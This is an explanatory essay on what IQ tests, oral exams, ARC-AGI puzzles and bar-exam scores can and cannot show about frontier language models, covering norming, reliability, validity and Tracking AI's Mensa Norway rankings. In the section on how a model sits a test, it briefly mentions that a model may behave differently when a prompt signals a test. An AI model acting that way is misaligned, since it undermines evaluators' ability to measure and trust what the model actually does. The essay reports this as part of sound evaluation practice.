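# Oral exams and IQ tests for frontier language models: what the scores can and cannot establish

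## What oral exams and IQ tests measure in people, and how a language model sits them

An IQ test is a set of short reasoning or knowledge problems, and its score shows how a person did compared with a large sample of other people. In an oral exam, the candidate answers aloud and the examiner chooses the next question based on the last answer. Psychologists and teachers developed both for people, but researchers and hobbyists now give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of text how to reply to the text they receive.

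An AI system got a perfect score on a test from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, according to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal NetEase. The report gives the score as 151, higher than 99.97 per cent of people. Sources disagree about what such a score shows. *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting aside the question of what intelligence is, estimating how rare a person who could match the machine would be, and using the bell curve to convert that rarity into an IQ. Sandle (2026), in *AI has passed the test but not the exam*, warns against taking a score above the human baseline as a sign that machines are approaching human-level cognition.

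### How an IQ score is made

An item is a single question or puzzle on a test. Items of one type, such as vocabulary questions, form a subtest. A professional IQ test is usually a battery, which is a set of subtests that a psychologist gives together and scores as a whole. Simpler tests use only one type of item. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free online test, has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one box empty, and the test-taker chooses which of six shapes completes the pattern. The puzzles get progressively harder. Each right answer earns one point and wrong answers lose none, so guessing can raise a score but not lower it.

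A raw score of 30 out of 35 means nothing by itself. Test makers therefore give the items to a norm group, a sample of people who stand for some population (often people of one age in one country), and express later results as a distance from that group's mean:

z = (raw score − mean of the norm group) ÷ standard deviation of the norm group

IQ = 100 + 15z

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. If the norm group averages 20 right answers with a standard deviation of 5, someone with 30 right answers is two standard deviations above the mean, so z = 2 and the IQ is 100 + 15 × 2 = 130. On a bell curve, about 2 per cent of people score at least that high. The mean of 100 and the 15 points per standard deviation are conventions. The psychologist Raymond Cattell used 24 points per standard deviation in his Culture Fair test, so a z of 2 on that test gives an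 IQ of 148.

An IQ score ranks a person against a norm group of other people, and a model's IQ is also based on a human norm group. A model with an "IQ of 130" got as many items right as a person who scores 130.

Mensa Norway only gives scores between 85 and 145, and 145 already corresponds to about one person in 740. A perfect paper therefore means "145 or more", and a figure such as 151 has to come from some other conversion. The LessWrong essay assigns scores well above that limit. Of roughly 4.1 million Americans born in a year, it counts about 7,000 who qualify for the AIME, a selective school mathematics contest, which is 1 in 600, or a "Math-IQ equivalent" of 144. By the same method, a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad is equivalent to 177, since about one American achieves it every two years, or 1 in 8 million. The arithmetic is correct, but no IQ test has a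 norm group anywhere near eight million people, and olympiad contestants are volunteers with years of training, so the rarity of a perfect score reflects interest and coaching as well as talent. The method ranks mathematical achievement in IQ units, which is useful for tracking progress but a weak basis for claims about intelligence.

### General, fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists treat 35 pattern puzzles as evidence about general intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. Factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlations, extracts from such data a single general factor, g, that accounts for much of the overlap. Spearman took g for a real general ability. Godfrey Thomson objected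 in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without one, for example if every test draws on an overlapping selection of many small, independent abilities. On either view, g describes how scores vary together across a population, so one high score from one test-taker, human or machine, provides no correlations to analyse.

Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and pattern grids like Mensa Norway's are the typical test of it. Crystallised intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge, as in a vocabulary test. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because a puzzle that is new to almost every person may resemble thousands of examples in the model's training data.

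John Horn, Cattell's student, added further broad abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll analysed more than 460 sets of test data and arrived at three layers: many narrow skills at the bottom, a handful of broad abilities above them, and g on top. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model merges this work and underlies many modern batteries. Its broad abilities include fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, processing speed, and visual and auditory processing. (Horn himself never accepted the top layer, so the model's name covers a disagreement about whether g exists.)

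A test made only of pattern grids covers only a small part of the CHC model. Mensa Norway tells visitors that its test is no substitute for a professional one. Journalists sometimes add a similar caution about machines. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a score of 136 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, notes that IQ mainly reflects abstract reasoning and pattern recognition, and does not fully represent factual accuracy, tool use or the planning of long tasks.

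### What an oral examiner adds

A written exam fixes its questions in advance and records only what the candidate writes, whereas an oral examiner can ask for reasons, challenge an answer or change the problem halfway through. *Using Oral Exams in Physics and Astronomy Courses* (Zanger, 2025) describes a three-step method for doing this. For example, in an exam on Ernest Rutherford's gold foil experiment, which led to the discovery of the atomic nucleus, the student first explains the apparatus and the surprising result. The student then applies the idea by explaining why Rutherford did not expect the atom's electrons to deflect the particle beam very much. Finally, the student extends the idea by explaining why a similar-looking set-up, in which physicists fire calcium nuclei at a metal target, produces superheavy elements instead. A student who has only memorised the lecture can give the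 first explanation but little more. Each question starts at 10 points and loses a point for every hint or correction from the examiner, so the mark reflects how much help the student needed, which a written exam cannot record.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) explain in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* why they turned to oral exams. Students in their course at New York University handed in well-argued project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision from their own project when questioned live. For a student, that gap suggests that someone or something else did the thinking. The inference applies less well to a language model, because it produces both the paper and its defence by the same process. In a model, follow-up questions can test whether its answers stay correct and consistent under pressure.

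Oral exams are hard to run consistently. Zanger worries that examiners expect more or less of a student because of the group they belong to or how they did last time, and that students get different hints because they make different mistakes. His 20-minute midterm covers only two of six or eight topics, and he has never used the method with a class of more than 15. A shared marking scheme and questions with one definite answer help with consistency, but such questions give up some of the open-ended probing that makes the format attractive.

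Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured how much examiners disagreed, using three language models that graded the same transcripts. In the first group of 36 students, Google's Gemini gave an average of 16.3 out of 20 and Anthropic's Claude gave 13.0. All three graders agreed exactly on 29 per cent of the individual marks. After each had received the other two's scores and reasons, exact agreement rose to 74 per cent. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they cannot rule out that the graders converged on shared mistakes.

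### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when someone repeats it, rewords it or has another examiner mark it. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability, r, as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. On the IQ scale, the typical error is 15 × √(1 − r) points. With r = 0.9, a good value, the error is 4.7 points, so an observed 130 is compatible with a true score from about 121 to 139, and small differences between two test-takers may be noise.

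A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable. Validity is the separate matter of how far evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. Under *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American professional bodies, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, so the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" is incorrect. For example, a mathematics test may be good at placing pupils in the right course, but using it to evaluate their teachers fairly would need separate evidence. The current edition dates from 2014, and a revision was due for public comment in early fall 2026, according to the National Council on Measurement in Education's *President's Message* (2026).

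An interpretation of a test score can be wrong because the test covers too little of the construct, the ability it is supposed to measure, or because something irrelevant affects the score, as when reading English slowly lowers someone's score on a mathematics test. One important kind of evidence for an interpretation is predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts something outside the test, such as later grades or job performance. Researchers have to check it for each outcome and each population, and psychologists have checked it for IQ tests in people.

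### How a model sits a test

A person taking Mensa Norway's test needs only a quiet room and 25 minutes, but before a model can take it, someone has to make a series of decisions, many of which change the score. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST noted in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for such testing were only beginning to emerge, and it published a draft set of them at the same time. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on that draft and advises outside evaluators.

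Evaluators first choose the prompt, the text containing the instructions and the test item. Human candidates all get the same instructions, but evaluators of models often try several prompts to find one that gets the best performance. This is legitimate if the aim is to learn what a model can do, but it can also fit the prompt to the test. The International Network therefore advises tuning the prompt on one part of the items, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and reporting results only on items not used for tuning.

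Whether a puzzle is presented as an image or in words also affects what the test measures. In *AIs ranked by IQ*, a blog post from March 2024, ChatGPT-4 sometimes used correct logic on the Mensa Norway puzzles but chose the wrong answer because it had misread the picture. To separate "bad thinking" from "bad vision", the blogger described all 35 grids in words, precisely enough for a clever blind person to draw them. ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, an estimated IQ of 85. That model is long out of date, but the problem is general. An image version tests vision as well as reasoning, while a verbal version does part of the reasoning for the model, since whoever describes the grid has already decided which features matter.

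Chance also affects scores. A model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software normally draws from them at random, so the same question can get different answers. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, gives the example of a simple sum that a chatbot usually, but not always, gets right. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, but answers can vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how a provider batches requests. Evaluators therefore run each item several times and must choose how to count the results. If a model answers an item correctly 80 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one of three attempts right (pass@3) and a 51 per cent chance of getting all three right (pass^3).

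Reasoning effort, the amount of intermediate working a model produces before it answers, generally raises scores and costs. A model with internet access may find the answers to a published test online, so the International Network recommends cutting access where the task does not need it. Scores can also depend on which company runs the model, because providers sometimes serve versions of the same model that differ in quality. A model may also behave differently when the prompt contains signs of a test. The guidance says that evaluators should report any remark a model makes about being tested, and that a lack of such remarks does not rule out the effect.

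A model does not get tired or nervous, and it often has no time limit. The 25-minute limit is part of Mensa Norway's IQ test, and a person who ran out of time at puzzle 28 might have solved 30 in an hour. A model that has no time limit takes a somewhat different test, even though its score is placed on a scale meant for people who had one.

### Four claims a score might support

Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that anyone who interprets a score should write out the whole argument from the answers to the conclusion, with every assumption on the way, and then check each step. For a language model the conclusions form a ladder, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

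1. The model answered these items.
2. It can answer items like these.
3. It has the ability that the test measures in people.
4. It is generally intelligent.

The bottom claim, about the model's score on these items, needs only honest scoring and a record of the conditions. Extending that claim to similar items is a sampling problem, provided the test was not in the model's training data. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions could have produced a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

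Such statistics cannot show that a model's score reflects the ability the test measures in people. That requires evidence that the items work the same way in models as in people, which psychometricians call measurement invariance when they compare human groups. There is some reason to doubt that they do. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was for 22 models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Models and people may find different things hard, though NIST also allows that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

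Establishing general intelligence requires still more evidence: high scores across many different abilities, some reason to think these abilities are related in models, and success on tasks that nobody designed as a test. For people, psychologists have a century of data linking performance on pattern puzzles to other abilities. Researchers have to test separately whether the same links hold in language models.

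## IQ tests and IQ-style puzzles given to language models

In early 2023, the Finnish assessment psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT part of the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the most common IQ test for adults. He described the session in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. Roivainen pasted in the questions from five of the six verbal subtests, which cover vocabulary, general knowledge, practical understanding, arithmetic and how two things are alike. He left out the sixth, Digit Span, in which a person repeats strings of digits, because he thought a chatbot had no short-term memory to test. He also left out the five nonverbal subtests because ChatGPT could not see pictures or handle blocks.

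ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9 per cent of the 2,450 Americans in the norm group. Roivainen then asked it for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The answer is Sebastian, but ChatGPT replied that it could not tell which Sebastian he meant.

In the norm group, people with a high verbal IQ usually have a high full-scale IQ too, and Roivainen remarked that by this standard ChatGPT looked very intelligent. But that correlation comes from people, and in 2023 nobody had data showing that it held for chatbots. The riddle is weak evidence against ChatGPT's intelligence, because it is one question with no norms. The only way to find out how a model would do on the other half of the battery was to administer it.

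### The same models on words and on pictures

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues turned the items of the fourth edition of the WAIS into prompts for ten models. They gave the picture subtests only to the models that accepted images. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and converted the marks using the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

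OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 150 on working memory, the highest possible score, and 141 on verbal comprehension, but only 58 on perceptual reasoning, which puts it in the lowest 1 per cent of people. The other models that could take images showed the same pattern. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest perceptual reasoning score, 81, which is around the tenth percentile. The 92 points between GPT-4o's highest and lowest scores are more than six standard deviations, so an average of its three scores would not describe any of them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues could not calculate a full-scale IQ because that requires processing-speed subtests, and they saw no way to give those to a model under the conditions the norms assume.

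The perfect memory scores also need careful interpretation. In Digit Span, a person hears the digits read aloud and has to remember them, whereas a model still has them in its prompt while it writes the answer. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that converting the test to text gave models this kind of advantage on some subtests. The conversion also caused some failures, because a few models took the instruction to listen literally and answered that they could not hear. Roivainen had expected Digit Span to be impossible for a chatbot, but a year later it was one of the easiest subtests, mainly because the written version is closer to copying than remembering.

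Sherif Abdelkarim, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and four colleagues found a smaller gap with a different test. They gave 18 models a self-scoring IQ test from 1996 with 14 sections, according to *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026). The smallest models scored between 89 and 110 and the largest between 111 and 131. The best models reached about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of the verbal questions correctly and 53 per cent of the numerical ones. Every model scored zero on the sections that required counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern.

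GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which Abdelkarim's team also tested, date from 2023, so the gap describes an earlier generation of models, even though Petrova's report is recent. The results of two side experiments are less dated. Bing Chat had three modes that ran the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The "creative" mode scored as high as 132, while the "balanced" mode scored lowest. The team also let one model criticise another's answers before a second attempt. A small model improved after criticism from a large one, but a large model got worse after criticism from a small one, because bad criticism led it to abandon correct answers. An IQ score therefore describes a model together with its instructions and any model that criticises its answers, and changing either can move the score by several points.

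### How Tracking AI works

Most of the AI IQ scores in the news come from Tracking AI, a website by the American journalist Maxim Lott, who put the 35 Mensa Norway puzzles into words in March 2024. According to NetEase (网易), he now gives the test to more than 30 models every week. Some models get his verbal descriptions and others get the original images, and the ranking lists the vision versions separately. Each published score is the average of a model's last seven runs, so a single lucky run has little effect. Lott publishes the models' answers in a searchable database.

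Mensa International credits Olav Hoel Dørum with the test's questions and scoring. It offers the same test on its own site for entertainment and does not accept the result for membership. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes the online version as practice for the authorised test, which costs 500 kroner. News reports often miss the difference between the two tests. 网易, for example, points out that a score of 151 is 21 points above Mensa's entry mark of 130.

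Lott added a second test in September 2024. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and o1 had solved 25 of the 35 public puzzles. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that Lott made a new set of questions and kept them off the internet, because the public puzzles might have been in o1's training data. o1 was also well ahead of other models on the new questions. Tracking AI has published both scores since then and calls the private set the offline test.

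### From guessing to a perfect score

In March 2024, several models got fewer than the 13 right answers needed for Mensa Norway's lowest score, 85. Lott noticed that each puzzle was worth 3 points at that end of the scale, so he continued the scale downwards at the same rate. Someone who picks at random among six options gets 35 ÷ 6, or about 5.8 puzzles right, which gives 63.5 by *AIs ranked by IQ*'s method. The weakest model got six right and scored 64. Later scores at the top of the scale fit the same straight line:

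IQ = 85 + 3 × (right answers − 13)

This scoring gives 145 for 33 right answers, 148 for 34 and 151 for 35. The highest score Mensa Norway reports to people is 145.

In early 2024, models lost points on easy puzzles as well as hard ones. According to 网易, Google's Gemini Advanced responded to the first and easiest puzzle by inventing a series of equations for a picture that contained no sums. Claude 3 scored highest that March, just above the human average of 100. The table below shows later scores and the number of right answers each implies. Both o3 scores come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro score comes from its *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*.

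| When | Model | Public test | Right answers (of 35) | Offline test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | 85 | 13 | – | *AIs ranked by IQ* |
| September 2024 | o1 | 121 | 25 | – | The Deep Dive |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 30 | 116 | CryptoSlate |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | 34.7 | – | CryptoSlate |
| July to September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 | 33 | 136 | ETtoday, 网易 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 151 | 35 | – | 网易 |

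Offline scores rose more slowly. For about a year after o3, no model scored above 130 on the private questions, while scores on the public test climbed above 140, according to iFeng's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026). In July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136. Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and the next group, which included Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 117 and 123. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 120 scores 136 or higher.

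Jaš and Gams suggest in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* that models may score higher on the public puzzles because they are familiar with them, but the offline questions could also be harder. Telling these explanations apart would require scores from people who had taken both tests, to show how the two scales compare. Neither ETtoday nor iFeng mentions any human sample behind the offline scores, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions. The offline test is therefore better evidence than the public one that models can solve puzzles they have not seen, but weaker evidence for any particular IQ.

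Jaš and Gams also extended the linear trends in Tracking AI's data from May 2024 to September 2025, predicting a public score of 170 and an offline score of 145 by September 2026. The offline prediction was not far off, as GPT-5.6 had reached 136 by July. The public prediction was impossible because the test has only 35 puzzles, and answering all of them correctly gives a score of 151.

### What one more right answer is worth

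Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got all 35 puzzles right in each of their last seven runs, so both score 151. A model that misses one puzzle in every run scores 148. By the formula from the previous section, a score of 151 is (151 − 100) ÷ 15 = 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 3,000 would score that high if scores follow a bell curve. A score of 148 is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or about one person in 1,450, so getting one more puzzle right roughly doubles the claimed rarity.

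About one person in 3,000 scores above 151, so a test maker would need a norm group of about 30,000 to expect even ten such people. A sample of 2,450, the size of the one behind Roivainen's test, would contain about one person above 151 and two above 148, so the difference between those scores would depend on a single person. Even professional tests have this problem. According to *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, scores on Wechsler tests with extended norms become unreliable above about 155.

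Mensa Norway's visitors chose to take an IQ test on a Mensa website, so it is doubtful that they represent the general population. No published norm data support scores of 148 and 151, which come from extending a straight line by two more puzzles and then reading the result off a bell curve. The line may be roughly right, but test-takers' scores can't be used to check it, because Mensa Norway reports 33 or more right answers as 145.

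Small differences near the top are also hard to interpret because they can come down to a single puzzle. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 and compares that to fewer than one person in 1,000. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 150, which CryptoSlate presents as higher than 99.96 per cent of people. If both scores are averages over seven runs, GPT-5.2 Pro made nine or ten mistakes in 245 answers and GPT-5.4 Pro made two or three, an improvement of about one puzzle per run. Only a few puzzles still separate the best models. According to 网易, nearly every model solves the first ten, while only five had solved puzzle 35 and only two had solved puzzle 33. The article prints puzzle 33 with its answer, so a future model may well have been trained on both. All puzzles carry the same weight, so missing only an easy puzzle lowers a model's score to 148, just as missing only puzzle 33 does.

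Seven perfect runs show that the two models solve these 35 puzzles reliably. They are weaker evidence about other puzzles of the same kind, because every run used the same 35. A model that could solve 92 per cent of all such puzzles would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting a random set of 35 entirely right, although it would average 32 right answers on new sets, equivalent to an IQ of about 142. A perfect score is therefore compatible with any IQ from about 142 upwards, including those too high for this test to measure.

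A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of puzzles. For *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 new matrix puzzles, with rules such as doubling and Fibonacci sequences that go beyond those in the Wechsler test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 of them (80 per cent), compared with 33 of 35 (94 per cent) on Mensa Norway, where it scores an IQ of 145. The new puzzles are probably harder, so the two results do not contradict each other, but converting both to IQs would give quite different scores.

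Tracking AI's data support a fairly strong claim about a narrow skill. In two and a half years, the best models went from the level of an average person to solving every puzzle on a test that hardly anyone completes without a mistake. But the test can no longer distinguish between the top models, and its scores reveal very little about how they compare with the most capable people.

The same study shows that a new test can quickly become too easy as well. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a benchmark called AIQ, with 428 questions in nine subtests, and made parts of it far harder than any human test. Its longest digit strings have 1,600 digits, compared with eight or nine on the WAIS. Gemini 3.0 Flash still answered every question in all four memory subtests correctly. The researchers measured progress against an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, instead of a human norm group, and found that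 the odds of a right answer were about 52 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This method avoids relying on the few people who score at the extremes, but the researchers expect that the questions will soon be too easy to measure further progress.

### What changes when the puzzle is in words

Lott's verbal descriptions were a fair way to test models that could not interpret images well, but they change the task and can make it easier or harder. If an arrow makes a quarter turn clockwise from one box to the next, a description might read "an arrow pointing up, an arrow pointing right, an arrow pointing down", and the model only has to continue a short sequence of words. If the third box in a row is the first two laid on top of each other, most people would see this at once, but a written version has to list every line and its position, and the model has to reconstruct the overlap from the list.

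For a long time, models did better on puzzles given in words than on puzzles given as images. In Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a ranking from June 2025, o3 led with 135, the top ten entries were all text-only, and the vision models ranked lower. This comparison does not show how much of the gap came from trouble reading the images and how much from the help that a written description gives, because the vision models had to work from the images without a description. Abdelkarim's difference between 125 and 103 is even harder to interpret because his text and picture sections contained different kinds of questions.

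The AIQ benchmark has a better design for this purpose. One of its subtests asks which combination of shapes will balance a scale, given up to three other scales that already balance. It comes in a picture version and a text version with 39 questions each, both built on the same type of equations. These are the percentages of right answers for successive Gemini models:

| Gemini model | Text | Picture |
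|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46.2 | 30.8 |
| 1.5 Pro | 61.5 | 28.2 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87.2 | 69.2 |
| 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 69.2 |
| 3.0 Flash | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 97.4 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models have an architectural bias towards language, and suggest that more data and computing power alone may not remove it. The first four rows fit that conclusion well, but the last does not, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 right in both versions. On this task the gap closed within a few generations of models. Another subtest, in which the model has to notice what is missing from a picture, such as an essential part of an object, supports their conclusion better. Scores on it rose only from 53 to 80 per cent over the same period.

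Tracking AI's recent results agree with the last row. The vision and text versions of GPT-5.6 all scored 136 on the offline test, according to ETtoday, and GPT-6 Astra got its perfect score on Mensa Norway from the original images. The objection that the descriptions gave away part of the solution was a good one in 2024 and 2025, but it does not apply to GPT-6 Astra's result, because the model was given no descriptions.

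### ARC-AGI, a puzzle test built for machines

In 2019, AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million. Chollet proposed that researchers stop equating intelligence with skill. A chess program, for example, can play extremely well because its makers gave it chess knowledge or enormous amounts of practice.

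François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to go with his definition of intelligence. A puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the left grid into the right one in every pair. For example, every enclosed area might become yellow, or each shape might fall to the bottom of the grid. The test-taker works out the rule, applies it to a new grid and fills in every cell of the answer. This looks like a Mensa puzzle, but there are no options to choose from, so guessing is practically useless. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only simple ideas that children pick up early, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

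ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format and makes the rules harder. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions and don't tell the player what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the games require. In *Avances en las pruebas para clasificar a las IAs*, Alvy (2026) describes a player trying things out and gradually deciding that one coloured block must be a door, another a conveyor and a third a tool for turning pieces.

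### ARC-AGI scores and costs

Scores on the first version barely moved for years and then jumped. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent within the competition's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing (quoted in Willison, 2024). He called it a surprising and important step. *AI reaches human-level performance on general intelligence test* (Bennett and Perrier, 2025) puts the average human score at about 85 per cent.

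This o3's score is hard to compare with a person's, partly because OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. The rules allow this, but Chollet's definition takes into account how much experience a system needed, and a person normally takes the test with no practice. The definition is also based on efficiency, so a score that took 172 times the normal computing effort should not get full credit. The o3 that OpenAI later put on sale scored lower, at 41 per cent with low reasoning effort and 53 per cent with medium, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. It scored only 3 per cent on the second version of the test.

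Costs have since fallen a long way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, highlights Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for its low price. The model scored 84.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, about the human average, at 17 cents per puzzle, and 33.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at 23 cents. The survey still concludes that no AI system has come close to matching humans' combination of high accuracy and low cost. Gemini's result already makes that conclusion look doubtful for version 1, at least if cost means money and excludes training. The survey also found that eight systems tested on both the public version 1 puzzles and the set the organisers withhold scored 5 to 38 percentage points lower on the withheld set.

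The o3 post on the Effective Altruism Forum takes the low ARC-AGI-2 scores as clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence, but says a high score would not be evidence of the opposite. These two claims are consistent if ARC-AGI-2 tests something that every general intelligence must have. But the organisers choose puzzles for being easy for people and hard for current AI, so each new version will start with low scores whatever else the models can do. A low score shows that the models have a particular weakness. How much that weakness matters depends on what else requires the same ability, which the puzzles alone cannot establish.

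### How ARC-AGI-3 counts efficiency

The third version builds Chollet's idea of efficiency into the score. According to *Schema* (2026), which describes the test in detail, it has 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own evaluations and 55 that they reserve for a competition. The games appear on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the later levels of each game combine the rules of earlier ones and count for more. The score for a level that the system completes compares its number of actions with a baseline from people who played the game for the first time:

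level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. In its example, the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, so the AI earns 1 per cent for the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person earns 25 per cent. One that needs fewer actions than the person can earn up to 115 per cent, and one that does not finish the level earns nothing for it.

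ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of a person's actions to the system's, so its scores look worse than ordinary percentages. In July 2026, most models scored about 2 per cent and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, almost 8 per cent, according to Alvy. A system could get 8 per cent by finishing every level of every game with three and a half times as many actions as a person, or by playing a few levels as well as a person and failing all the others. The total does not distinguish between these very different systems. Models released since July may have done considerably better.

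Scores for this version also come from two quite different settings. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a system in the competition has openly available weights and runs offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, while tests of commercial models on the public games have no such limits and no standard verification. The paper also points out that only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. The measure therefore covers one part of Chollet's definition, how much a system has to try out before it understands a new game, but leaves out the computing during the test and all the experience from training.

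GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on Tracking AI's offline test in the same month that its Max version scored almost 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. It ranked above 99 per cent of people on the first kind of abstract puzzle but was far less efficient than people on the second. The scores cannot be compared directly because the 8 per cent is not a percentile, but differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. A matrix puzzle states the goal and shows everything the solver needs on one page, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out the goal and discover the rules by acting.

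## Fixed written examinations, from licensing tests to Humanity's Last Exam

The puzzles in Mensa Norway's test and ARC-AGI require almost no knowledge, whereas a written exam mostly tests what a candidate has learned. Professions use written exams to decide who may practise, so a pass sounds like evidence that a model could do the job. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, the test for new lawyers in most US states, and put that score at about the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. GPT-4's score was well above the pass mark, which most states set between 260 and 270.

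### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The percentile was harder to defend than the pass. Eric Martínez of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that it seemed to come from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many February candidates are people who failed then, so February scores are considerably lower. Martínez estimated where 298 would fall in other groups:

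| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates (OpenAI's figure) | about 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last drop comes mostly from excluding the candidates who failed. If 62 of every 100 first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, and 27 of those 62 failed, then excluding those 27 leaves GPT-4 ahead of 35 people out of 73, or 48 per cent.

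The right comparison group depends on the claim. The pass mark is enough to judge whether GPT-4 could pass. A comparison with qualified lawyers requires the bottom row, where GPT-4 is about average overall but weak on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions are. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with the marking of the written parts, so even the 15th percentile is uncertain. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these figures don't measure current models.

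### Why MMLU stopped separating the best models

Tests written for models usually drop the human comparison group and report the percentage of right answers. For years the standard test was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law, and each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent. Leading models now score above 90 per cent, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, says on the page for its newer exam that good MMLU results are no longer a strong sign of progress.

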